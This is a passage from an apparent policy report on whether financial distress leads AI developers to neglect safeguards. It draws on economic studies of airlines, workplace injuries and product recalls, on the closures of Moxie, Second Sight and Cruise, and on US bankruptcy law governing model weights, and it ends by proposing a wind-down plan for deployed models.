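Promises of safety resources are a better guide to what happens when safety work competes with other spending. In the best-known case, OpenAI announced a team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years. Within a year, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

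Fortune reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. OpenAI's internal records are not public, but Jan Leike, one of the departing leaders, said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI was growing quickly at the time, so a developer can fail to deliver promised safety resources even when it has plenty of money.

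The promise was also vague. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the team was due 20. Those 20 units would be only 2% of the company's capacity if it later grew to 1,000. It was unclear, too, whether the team would have 20 units throughout the four years or five new units each year.

The industry has since made smaller promises. The 5 to 10% shift toward safety stated in September 2026 means little without a starting point and a definition of safety work. A developer could meet such a target by relabelling existing projects, or by counting research on future models while cutting the monitoring of current ones.

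Promising a fixed percentage of resources to safeguards is particularly unsuitable for a company in financial trouble. If a developer promises 10% of its computing power to safeguards and then loses a third of its capacity, it can keep its promise while cutting the safeguards by a third, even though the model is just as dangerous as before. A promise to review at least 90% of flagged sessions, or to keep eight months of safeguards funded, would not weaken as the company shrank.

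### What an outsider could check

Customers know within minutes if a company withdraws a model, but only people inside the company can see whether it has delayed training. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to begin training. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently decided to delay training a new base model for more than a month, and it could face legal action if that statement were false. The prospectus is therefore evidence of some delay, but it doesn't confirm the exact dates.

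Evaluators with access to a company's internal data could also check its computing records to see when a training run began or how much capacity went to monitoring. METR's researchers reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI.

To check a promise about computing power, evaluators would need the company's total capacity, a fixed definition of safety work and usage records for the whole period. They would also have to test the safeguards, because a company can use the promised computing power on monitoring that doesn't work.

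## Whether losing money makes operators less safe

A financial trigger rests on the assumption that a company runs its product less safely when it is losing money. If that assumption is wrong, the trigger will mostly restrict models whose safeguards are sound. Nobody appears to have tested it on AI developers. Economists have tested it on airlines, factories, mines and shops, and most found that financial pressure makes safety or quality worse, usually by a modest amount. Some of these effects appear in companies that are far from bankruptcy.

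### Why owners might gamble

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Once a company owes more than it owns, that money is already gone. Further losses fall on lenders and the public, but the shareholders would still profit from a recovery.

Suppose a developer has debts of 100. If it stops operating, its assets are worth 90 and the lenders take all 90. If it keeps running a badly monitored model, there is a 60% chance that its assets grow to 130, and a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out the assets and does 300 of harm to outsiders.

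| | Owners | Lenders | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Continue and succeed (60%) | 30 | 100 | 0 | 130 |
| Continue and fail (40%) | 0 | 0 | −300 | −300 |
| **Expected result of continuing** | **18** | **60** | **−120** | **−42** |

The owners expect 18 from continuing and nothing from stopping, so they continue, even though this lowers the expected total for everyone from 90 to −42. They would make the same choice even if the chance of success were only 1%. Continuing raises that total only if the chance of success is above about 91%.

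If the company owed only 20, the owners would stop, because they would keep 70 by stopping and could expect only 66 from continuing. They start to prefer the gamble once the debts pass 30, when the company could still repay its lenders three times over. The exact point depends on the invented odds, but owners can be tempted to gamble long before the company is insolvent. The harm to outsiders doesn't affect their choice at any level of debt, because a company with no assets left cannot pay for it.

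A company can also neglect safety without gambling. It may skip a safeguard that would save money later because it lacks the cash now, or stop protecting its reputation because it expects to close soon. The design of a trigger should depend on why the company neglects safety. A reserve solves the problem if the company only lacks cash, but if the owners want to gamble, the reserve also has to be out of their reach, or they will spend it on the gamble.

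### Lenders, managers and reputation

The lenders in the example would want the company to stop, since they would get 90 instead of an expected 60. But their interests match the public's only because the disaster also destroys the assets. If the disaster left assets of 100 and the victims could not prove that the model caused the harm, the lenders would receive their full 100 whether or not the disaster happened, and would prefer that the company continue.

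Lenders gain influence over a borrower that breaks a covenant, a condition of the loan such as a minimum level of earnings. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe for rank-and-file employees. This finding is a reason not to rely on lenders to protect other people, even if they are good at protecting their own money.

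Managers are often more cautious than shareholders, who can spread their money across many companies. A chief executive has one reputation and one job, and may not find another after a disaster. That caution probably fades when the company's failure would end the manager's career anyway.

Reputation also restrains a company, though debt seems to weaken its effect. *Running on Empty*, a study of US supermarkets, used price-survey data to track how often products were out of stock, and found more shortages at chains that had taken on heavy debt. Those chains seemed willing to risk losing customers to save cash for debt payments. Reputation should protect an AI developer's monitoring even less, because customers can't see how many flagged sessions nobody reviewed the way shoppers can see an empty shelf.

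### Airlines

Airlines are a good test because accidents are hard to conceal and US carriers had to report their finances. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used each airline's margin from the year before, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low margin. She also allowed for differences such as flight length, experience and Alaska's harsh conditions.

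An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. In her main model, the association narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. It became larger and more precise when she compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

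The effect seemed strongest among smaller airlines. Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents for the six largest. She suggested this might be because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervised them more closely, or because they could raise money more easily. Today's leading AI developers can also raise money easily, but no agency inspects them as the FAA inspects airlines.

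Rose also studied incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, which were almost 30 times as common as accidents. Among small airlines between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with roughly 4% to 8% fewer incidents. Among the largest airlines, the more profitable ones reported more incidents, but Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines may report a higher fraction of their incidents. The same problem would arise with AI, because a developer that dismissed half its reviewers would probably record fewer incidents.

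A later study by Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a press release from his university, BYU. For every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Perhaps managers close to a target make small compromises on safety to reach it, which would not help managers who have missed it badly. Rose's model could not have detected this pattern because it assumed that higher profit would always push the accident rate in the same direction. If Madsen is right, a trigger that responds only to severe losses would miss the airlines most likely to have an accident.

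*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines' service quality, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, also fell when they were in financial distress. Bankruptcy affected quality differently. This may be because a bankrupt US airline can stop paying many of its old debts under court supervision, which leaves more cash for running flights. A developer struggling to avoid bankruptcy could therefore be more dangerous than one already in it. However, mishandled baggage is only loosely related to safety, and passengers complain about it immediately.

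### Injuries and recalls

The most detailed evidence comes from workplace injuries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched official US injury records to company accounts for 2002 to 2009. The sample covered 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies, with 43,721 yearly observations.

When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by about 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Debt in later years did not predict earlier injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

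The results for cash are less helpful to supporters of financial triggers. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries than other companies, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
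- When credit markets froze in late 2007, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due were suddenly short of cash. Their injuries rose.
- As oil prices rose during the 2000s, oil companies had more money to spend on their other businesses, and injuries in those businesses fell.

For cash-flow changes of equal size, injury rates changed by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9% across the three events. Each comparison has weaknesses. Before the credit freeze, injuries at the two groups of companies were already following different trends. The oil comparison included only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry, the tax result was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. However, a single hidden flaw could explain all three results only if it affected three unrelated events in the same way, so a shortage of money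 is the more likely explanation.

Cohn and Wardlaw also acknowledged that Filer and Golbe (2003) had found the opposite, with fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. But that study's sample was small, and a company can cut safety spending in ways that an inspector would not record as a violation. Other work fits the theory of gambling owners better. Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only among airlines that owed more than they owned.

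Injuries also cost employers money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated the cost at about $99,000 per injury, although they warned against relying on the exact figure. Part of that cost is the higher pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If companies short of money cut safety even when they bear some of the cost themselves, they may cut it further when the victims are strangers who can't demand anything in return for the risk.

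Customers face a similar risk. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher likelihood of distress, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure because somebody has to find the defect first, so a company that stopped testing its products might recall fewer of them, at least for a while.

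### Nuclear plants under new owners

The nuclear industry appears to be a counterexample. After US states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at reactors that were sold with changes at reactors that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hausman reported fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for employees. She called the estimates noisy because unsafe events are infrequent.

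The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting several problems with the data and methods, they found that it was much smaller and less significant. They also found no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. The sales may not have made reactors safer, but neither study suggests that they made reactors more dangerous.

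This evidence concerns the profit motive rather than a shortage of money, since the new owners had just bought power plants and presumably had funds. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, which gives a profit-seeking owner a reason to prevent malfunctions. An AI model, by contrast, can keep earning fees after its monitoring has failed. If the model stopped automatically whenever its monitoring failed, managers would have a similar incentive to maintain the monitoring.

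### When business is good

Companies can also become less safe when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. Time spent on safety reduces production, which costs the mine more when metal is expensive. But when a mine received more cash without any change in the value of its output, injuries fell. A shortage of money and a rush to produce can therefore both make a company less safe.

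Investors' expectations may create the same kind of pressure. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to The Pump Handle. Like Madsen's result, this suggests that the danger is greatest when a small saving would reach a target. Anthropic has faced such forecasts since its shares began trading. A developer $50 million short of its forecast could make up the difference by postponing outside tests for one quarter, and the delay would not show up in any measure of solvency.

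AI developers in 2026 were more like mines in a boom than airlines in a slump, because demand was growing fast, computing power was scarce, and every week of delay could help a rival. A financial trigger can't catch neglect during a boom, such as OpenAI's reported failure to give its safety team the promised computing power. A developer whose finances are well above the trigger might also wrongly take that as proof that its safeguards are adequate.

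### How far the results carry over

The average effects in these studies are too small to justify halting a model. If financial pressure raised the expected harm in the safety-case example by 12%, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.56 serious harms a year, well within the limit of one, whereas the cut in review coverage raised it to 4. A board learns far more by checking its own safeguards than by applying an average from another industry.

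Still, averages mostly reflect ordinary good and bad years, so they are weak evidence about a developer that loses a third of its safety budget in six months. Its safeguards could suffer much more damage than those of a typical company in these samples.

There are other reasons to expect a larger effect in AI. Airlines and factories have accidents often enough for managers to notice when standards slip, but a developer might run a poorly monitored model for years before a catastrophe. AI developers also face fewer inspections, and most of the people their models might harm have no bargaining power with them.

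But frontier developers are large companies, and the largest airlines' accident rates did not clearly depend on their profits. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic would have little reason to cut monitoring after an ordinary bad quarter.

Anthropic's spending commitments make its long-term position less certain. Most of the studies measure financial pressure by debt, so researchers applying their methods to AI developers would need to count such commitments too.

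The evidence justifies promptly inspecting a developer's safeguards after a major loss. It doesn't establish how large the loss must be, and none of the studies identifies a level of debt or cash at which safety drops sharply.

### A direct test

Rose could study airlines because the government had collected their accounts and accident reports for decades. Cohn and Wardlaw relied on injury logs that employers had to keep. AI developers publish almost nothing comparable. California requires them to report serious incidents, but these are rare.

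A researcher would need consistently defined monthly figures from each developer on spending and headcount for monitoring, human review, security and outside testing. The researcher would also need each developer's cash, debts, fixed commitments and progress toward its revenue targets, and a record of changes in the model's abilities and use.

The best measure of safety would probably be the share of outside testers' dangerous requests that the safeguards catch each month, since it doesn't depend on how hard the company looks for problems. The testers could also record how long staff took to respond to each alert.

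Ideally, the researcher would study a loss unrelated to safety, such as the collapse of an investor that had backed two developers but not the others. If those two developers' catch rates fell afterwards and the others' did not, the loss would be a likely cause. A developer that loses money because of a safety scandal may also improve its safeguards, which would hide the effect of the loss.

There are only a few frontier developers, so a researcher would have to follow several models and safeguards at each one. Even then, a single company's management could distort the result.

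Serious harms would be too rare to show whether a spending cut had made a developer less safe. If there were one a year, reliably detecting a 10% increase would take roughly 1,600 years of data from before the cut and another 1,600 from after it. Testers could usually detect a fall in the safeguards' catch rate from 95% to 90% by sending about 430 harmful test requests before the cut and 430 after it. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could start sending these requests now, while both companies have plenty of money, to establish a baseline for comparison after a major loss.

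## What happens to a running product when the money ends

A board that keeps a model running while it looks for new funding usually assumes it can still close the service in an orderly way if the search fails. Supporters of financial triggers doubt this, because an orderly closure takes staff and money, and a developer that waits may have neither. No frontier developer appears to have run out of money with a model in service, so the evidence has to come from other technology companies.

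### Four products that lost their funding

Moxie was a $799 talking robot for children that relied on AI running on remote servers. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had failed, and that the robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). The lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Parents would get no refunds and could not reach support staff, according to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*. The terms of service let the company end the service at any time without notice.

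The servers ran for about seven more weeks, until 30 January 2025, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*. In that time, former engineers produced OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run the robot from a home computer if it received an update before the servers closed. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* rules out technical support and security patches, and does not assure owners that the software meets consumer protection rules. Customer support ended first, and the service followed as the company headed for dissolution. Neither notice mentions anyone still checking what the robots said to children during those seven weeks.

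Second Sight stopped supporting its Argus II retinal implant while people still had it in their bodies. The implant gives some blind people a crude form of vision, and more than 350 people had received it. In 2019 the company stopped making the implant but promised to keep supporting it "for years to come". Strickland and Harris (2022), in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants*, found that the company ran out of money eight months later and told none of the patients. Second Sight (2020) announced that it would lay off about 84 of its 108 employees from 31 March and pursue an "orderly wind down". One patient needed an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour and could not find out whether the scan was safe with the implant.

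The company itself survived. It merged with another business in 2022, according to MedTech Dive, and limited support later resumed using leftover external parts. *Orphan medical devices* reports that 300 to 350 patients had no assured support between 2020 and 2023, and that neither US nor EU rules properly covered the gap. In August 2026 the firm's newer brain implant seemed headed for yet another owner, according to *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026). The safety work had ended first, and the implants kept running without it until they failed. An AI model could also keep running after its developer's safety work ends.

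Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped its driverless service before its funding ended. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who fell in front of a Cruise car. The car braked, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The next day, Cruise showed state officials a video that ended before the dragging, according to the state's motor vehicle regulator (California DMV, 2023). On 24 October, the regulator suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits immediately, with no end date (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

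Cruise grounded its fleet, cut a quarter of its staff and later resumed some operations, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise to Slash 1,000 Jobs as Robotaxi Service Shutters*. GM reduced its spending after the collision, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, but did not end robotaxi funding until 10 December 2024, more than 13 months after Cruise grounded its fleet. Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million, according to KQED. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and expected to save over $1 billion a year. Riders learned that the service would not return, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Cruise Cuts Workers 50% & Gives Control to GM* (2025).

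This was the most orderly of the closures, but a struggling AI developer may have neither a regulator that can suspend its permit nor a rich parent company. A stored model also needs much more guarding than a parked car.

Builder.ai, which claimed to build software with AI, is less informative. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 2 June 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, gives a different case name and a later date, but Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* gives the same name as Morgan Lewis. The case largely concerned allegations that the company had exaggerated the role of its AI while human programmers did the work. None of these legal accounts covers when customers lost their service or whether any safety work had stopped before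 then.

### Who would control the weights

If a frontier developer went bankrupt in the United States, its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) would become part of the bankruptcy estate, the property from which creditors recover what they can.

In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the existing managers normally stay in control under court supervision. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over and sells the assets. The court may let the trustee run the business for a limited period, but only if this serves the estate and an orderly liquidation. Chapter 7 would therefore usually take the model offline. That is safer for the public than running it unmonitored, but it could give hospitals and other users who depend on the model almost no time to switch.

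Courts have decided very little about AI models. Chafetz and colleagues concentrate on businesses that adapt or rent someone else's model and may have little to sell. They deliberately leave out companies that both develop and provide a model, as frontier developers do. A frontier developer would normally own its weights, which might be among its most valuable assets.

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate sell assets free of most existing claims. The highest bidder for a model might be a careful rival or a company with no safety team. Bankruptcy law places a partial check on sales of personal data. If a sale would breach the company's privacy policy, the court may appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, who reports on the risks but cannot block the sale, according to Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, state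 attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court held that state privacy laws still applied to the sale.

No comparable official examines whether a buyer can control a dangerous model. Export controls might block a foreign buyer, but they would not require an American buyer to hire reviewers.

Unsettled legal questions could also delay a sale, and someone has to keep the weights secure in the meantime. Spencer Fane notes that courts haven't decided whether a model becomes unusable if the owners of its training data revoke their licences, and that a buyer may be liable for its own use of a model trained on unlicensed work.

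Creditors would have a reason to pay for securing the model's weights, because a theft could destroy much of their sale value. The law protects weights mainly as trade secrets, if at all, and Baker Donelson points out that a company that has cut its security may struggle to show it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Creditors have less reason to fund human review of misuse, because it does little for the sale price.

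### Contracts and computing power

Under section 365, a bankrupt company can keep the unfinished contracts it wants and reject the rest. A developer with huge computing commitments could drop capacity it no longer needed, leaving the supplier to claim damages alongside other creditors. But to keep a contract, it must make up any missed payments. In Chapter 7, most such contracts lapse after 60 days unless the trustee keeps them or the court allows more time. A supplier usually can't cancel just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, but it doesn't have to provide computing power for free.

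US courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company may keep a non-exclusive licence to someone else's patents or copyrights without the owner's consent. According to Morgan Lewis, the federal appeals courts for the Third and Ninth Circuits hold that it may not. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies based in San Francisco, so they would probably face this strict rule whether they filed in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, or in California, which is in the Ninth. A vendor of monitoring software could then refuse consent or demand a higher price, and the model might lose a safeguard while people were still using it.

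Customers who use a model over the internet would probably have no right to continued access. A company that holds its own licensed copy of the weights may be better protected. If the developer rejects the license contract in bankruptcy, Section 365(n) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code could let the company keep using the weights as long as it keeps paying royalties. The developer would generally no longer have to supply updates or monitoring, so the model could stay in use with less supervision.

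Baker Donelson suggests that customers negotiate an escrow, in which an independent agent holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the developer becomes insolvent. This is sensible for a business that depends on an ordinary model. But if a frontier model's safety case relies on monitoring, the escrow would give more people the weights just as the developer lost the ability to supervise them. It would be much safer if the agent could release the weights only to an operator with approved safeguards.

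A developer in Chapter 11 would probably also need a new loan. These lenders often take security over substantially all of the company's assets, according to Chafetz and colleagues, and they commonly insist on an agreed budget. If that budget left out human review, the managers might need the lender's consent to restore it.

### When public safety comes before creditors

Bankruptcy does not exempt a company from safety law. A filing stops most lawsuits and debt collection, but governments can still enforce health and safety rules. They generally cannot use this exception to collect money judgments. Under 28 U.S.C. 959(b), a trustee, or managers who have stayed in control, must run the property according to the valid laws of the state where it is located. Some courts apply this duty only while the business is operating, not while a trustee is selling it off.

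The Supreme Court added another limit in *Midlantic* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, had gone bankrupt with contaminated oil stored at sites in New York and New Jersey. The trustee abandoned the New York site because cleaning it up would have been a net cost to the estate, then removed its guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. The court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards.

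Weights could become a similar burden once newer models had made them almost worthless to a buyer. They might still be useful to an attacker, so they would need secure storage, which would cost money and bring creditors nothing. A trustee would then have the same reason to abandon them that Quanta's trustee had to abandon the oil.

All these limits depend on another law that requires the safeguard. New York and New Jersey had laws on hazardous waste, but neither California nor New York sets a minimum rate for reviewing a model's flagged sessions. The closest law is California's SB 53, under which a trustee running the model would probably have to follow the developer's published safety framework but could presumably weaken it by the same procedure that managers can use. The *Midlantic* ruling also doesn't cover speculative future harm, and showing that a missing reviewer will lead to a disaster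 is much harder than showing that a tank is leaking.

Fines would add little pressure, because in a Chapter 7 case penalties for earlier violations rank behind ordinary creditors' claims unless they compensate someone for a financial loss.

A clear legal duty to monitor the model would make it easier for a trustee to keep paying reviewers. The necessary costs of running an estate normally come ahead of ordinary unsecured debts, so a trustee who needed reviewers to run the model lawfully could justify paying them first. Without such a duty, creditors could object that the reviewers' wages reduced the money left for them.

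Congress has already required more protection for hospital patients. When a health care business goes bankrupt, the court must normally appoint an ombudsman within 30 days to monitor patients' care. A trustee who closes the business must also try to transfer the patients to another provider.

### What a wind-down plan would need

Since bankruptcy law offers little help, a developer would have to make most of the arrangements while it still had money. Large US banks already have to file plans, known as living wills, for their own orderly failure. The table adapts ideas from several fields to a deployed model.

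| Part of the plan | What the developer would arrange | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A fixed closing date, early warning to users, and longer access for approved users who cannot switch quickly | Approved access comes from O'Brien and colleagues; the rest is inferred from Moxie and Second Sight |
| Monitoring | Money for review, security and incident response until the closing date | Nuclear decommissioning funds; their use for monitoring is inferred |
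| Computing power and licences | Prepaid capacity for the safeguards, and advance consent from licensors | Inferred from bankruptcy law |
| Weights | Secure storage, sale only to an operator with adequate safeguards, or deletion | O'Brien and colleagues include destroying a model; the storage and sale terms are inferred |
| User data | Deletion, or transfer within the limits of the privacy policy | Existing bankruptcy and privacy law |
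| Authority | A named person, with a deputy, who can switch off the model and spend the money | Bank receivers and health care ombudsmen; the exact powers are inferred |

The money should sit in a trust outside the developer's control, like a nuclear decommissioning fund, because creditors could claim an ordinary company account.

The plan also needs a fixed closing date, because the last few users are expensive. The developer in the earlier examples spent $250 million a month on safeguards. Suppose $100 million of this is a fixed cost and the rest falls in proportion to use. If use drops to 60% of its original level in the second month and 20% in the third, three months of safeguards cost $570 million ($250 million, then $190 million, then $130 million). Serving the last 5% of use after that would cost another $107.5 million a month. The savings may be smaller than this, because some people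 might rush to misuse the model before it closed.

Deletion is the safest outcome for a dangerous model that nobody can afford to guard, but it would be hard to arrange in bankruptcy. A trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, so the trustee would object to destroying a valuable asset unless a law or court order required it. The developer would need to agree with its lenders in advance on the conditions for deletion. In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A wind-down plan would have to cover what happens to those weights afterward.

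The person in charge needs staff as well as authority. Second Sight appointed an acting chief executive to guide its wind-down, yet patients still could not get answers to urgent medical questions. An AI developer should therefore set aside enough money to pay key reviewers and security staff to stay until the wind-down is complete. The person in charge should also have a list of every copy of the weights, including those held by cloud companies, and a contractual right to have each one deleted.

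None of this works for weights that a developer has already published. Anyone may have copied them, and neither the developer nor a court can recall the copies. A failing company might want to publish its weights so that users can keep running the model, much as Embodied released software to keep its robots running. If the model was safe only because somebody monitored its use, publishing the weights would make the loss of monitoring permanent.
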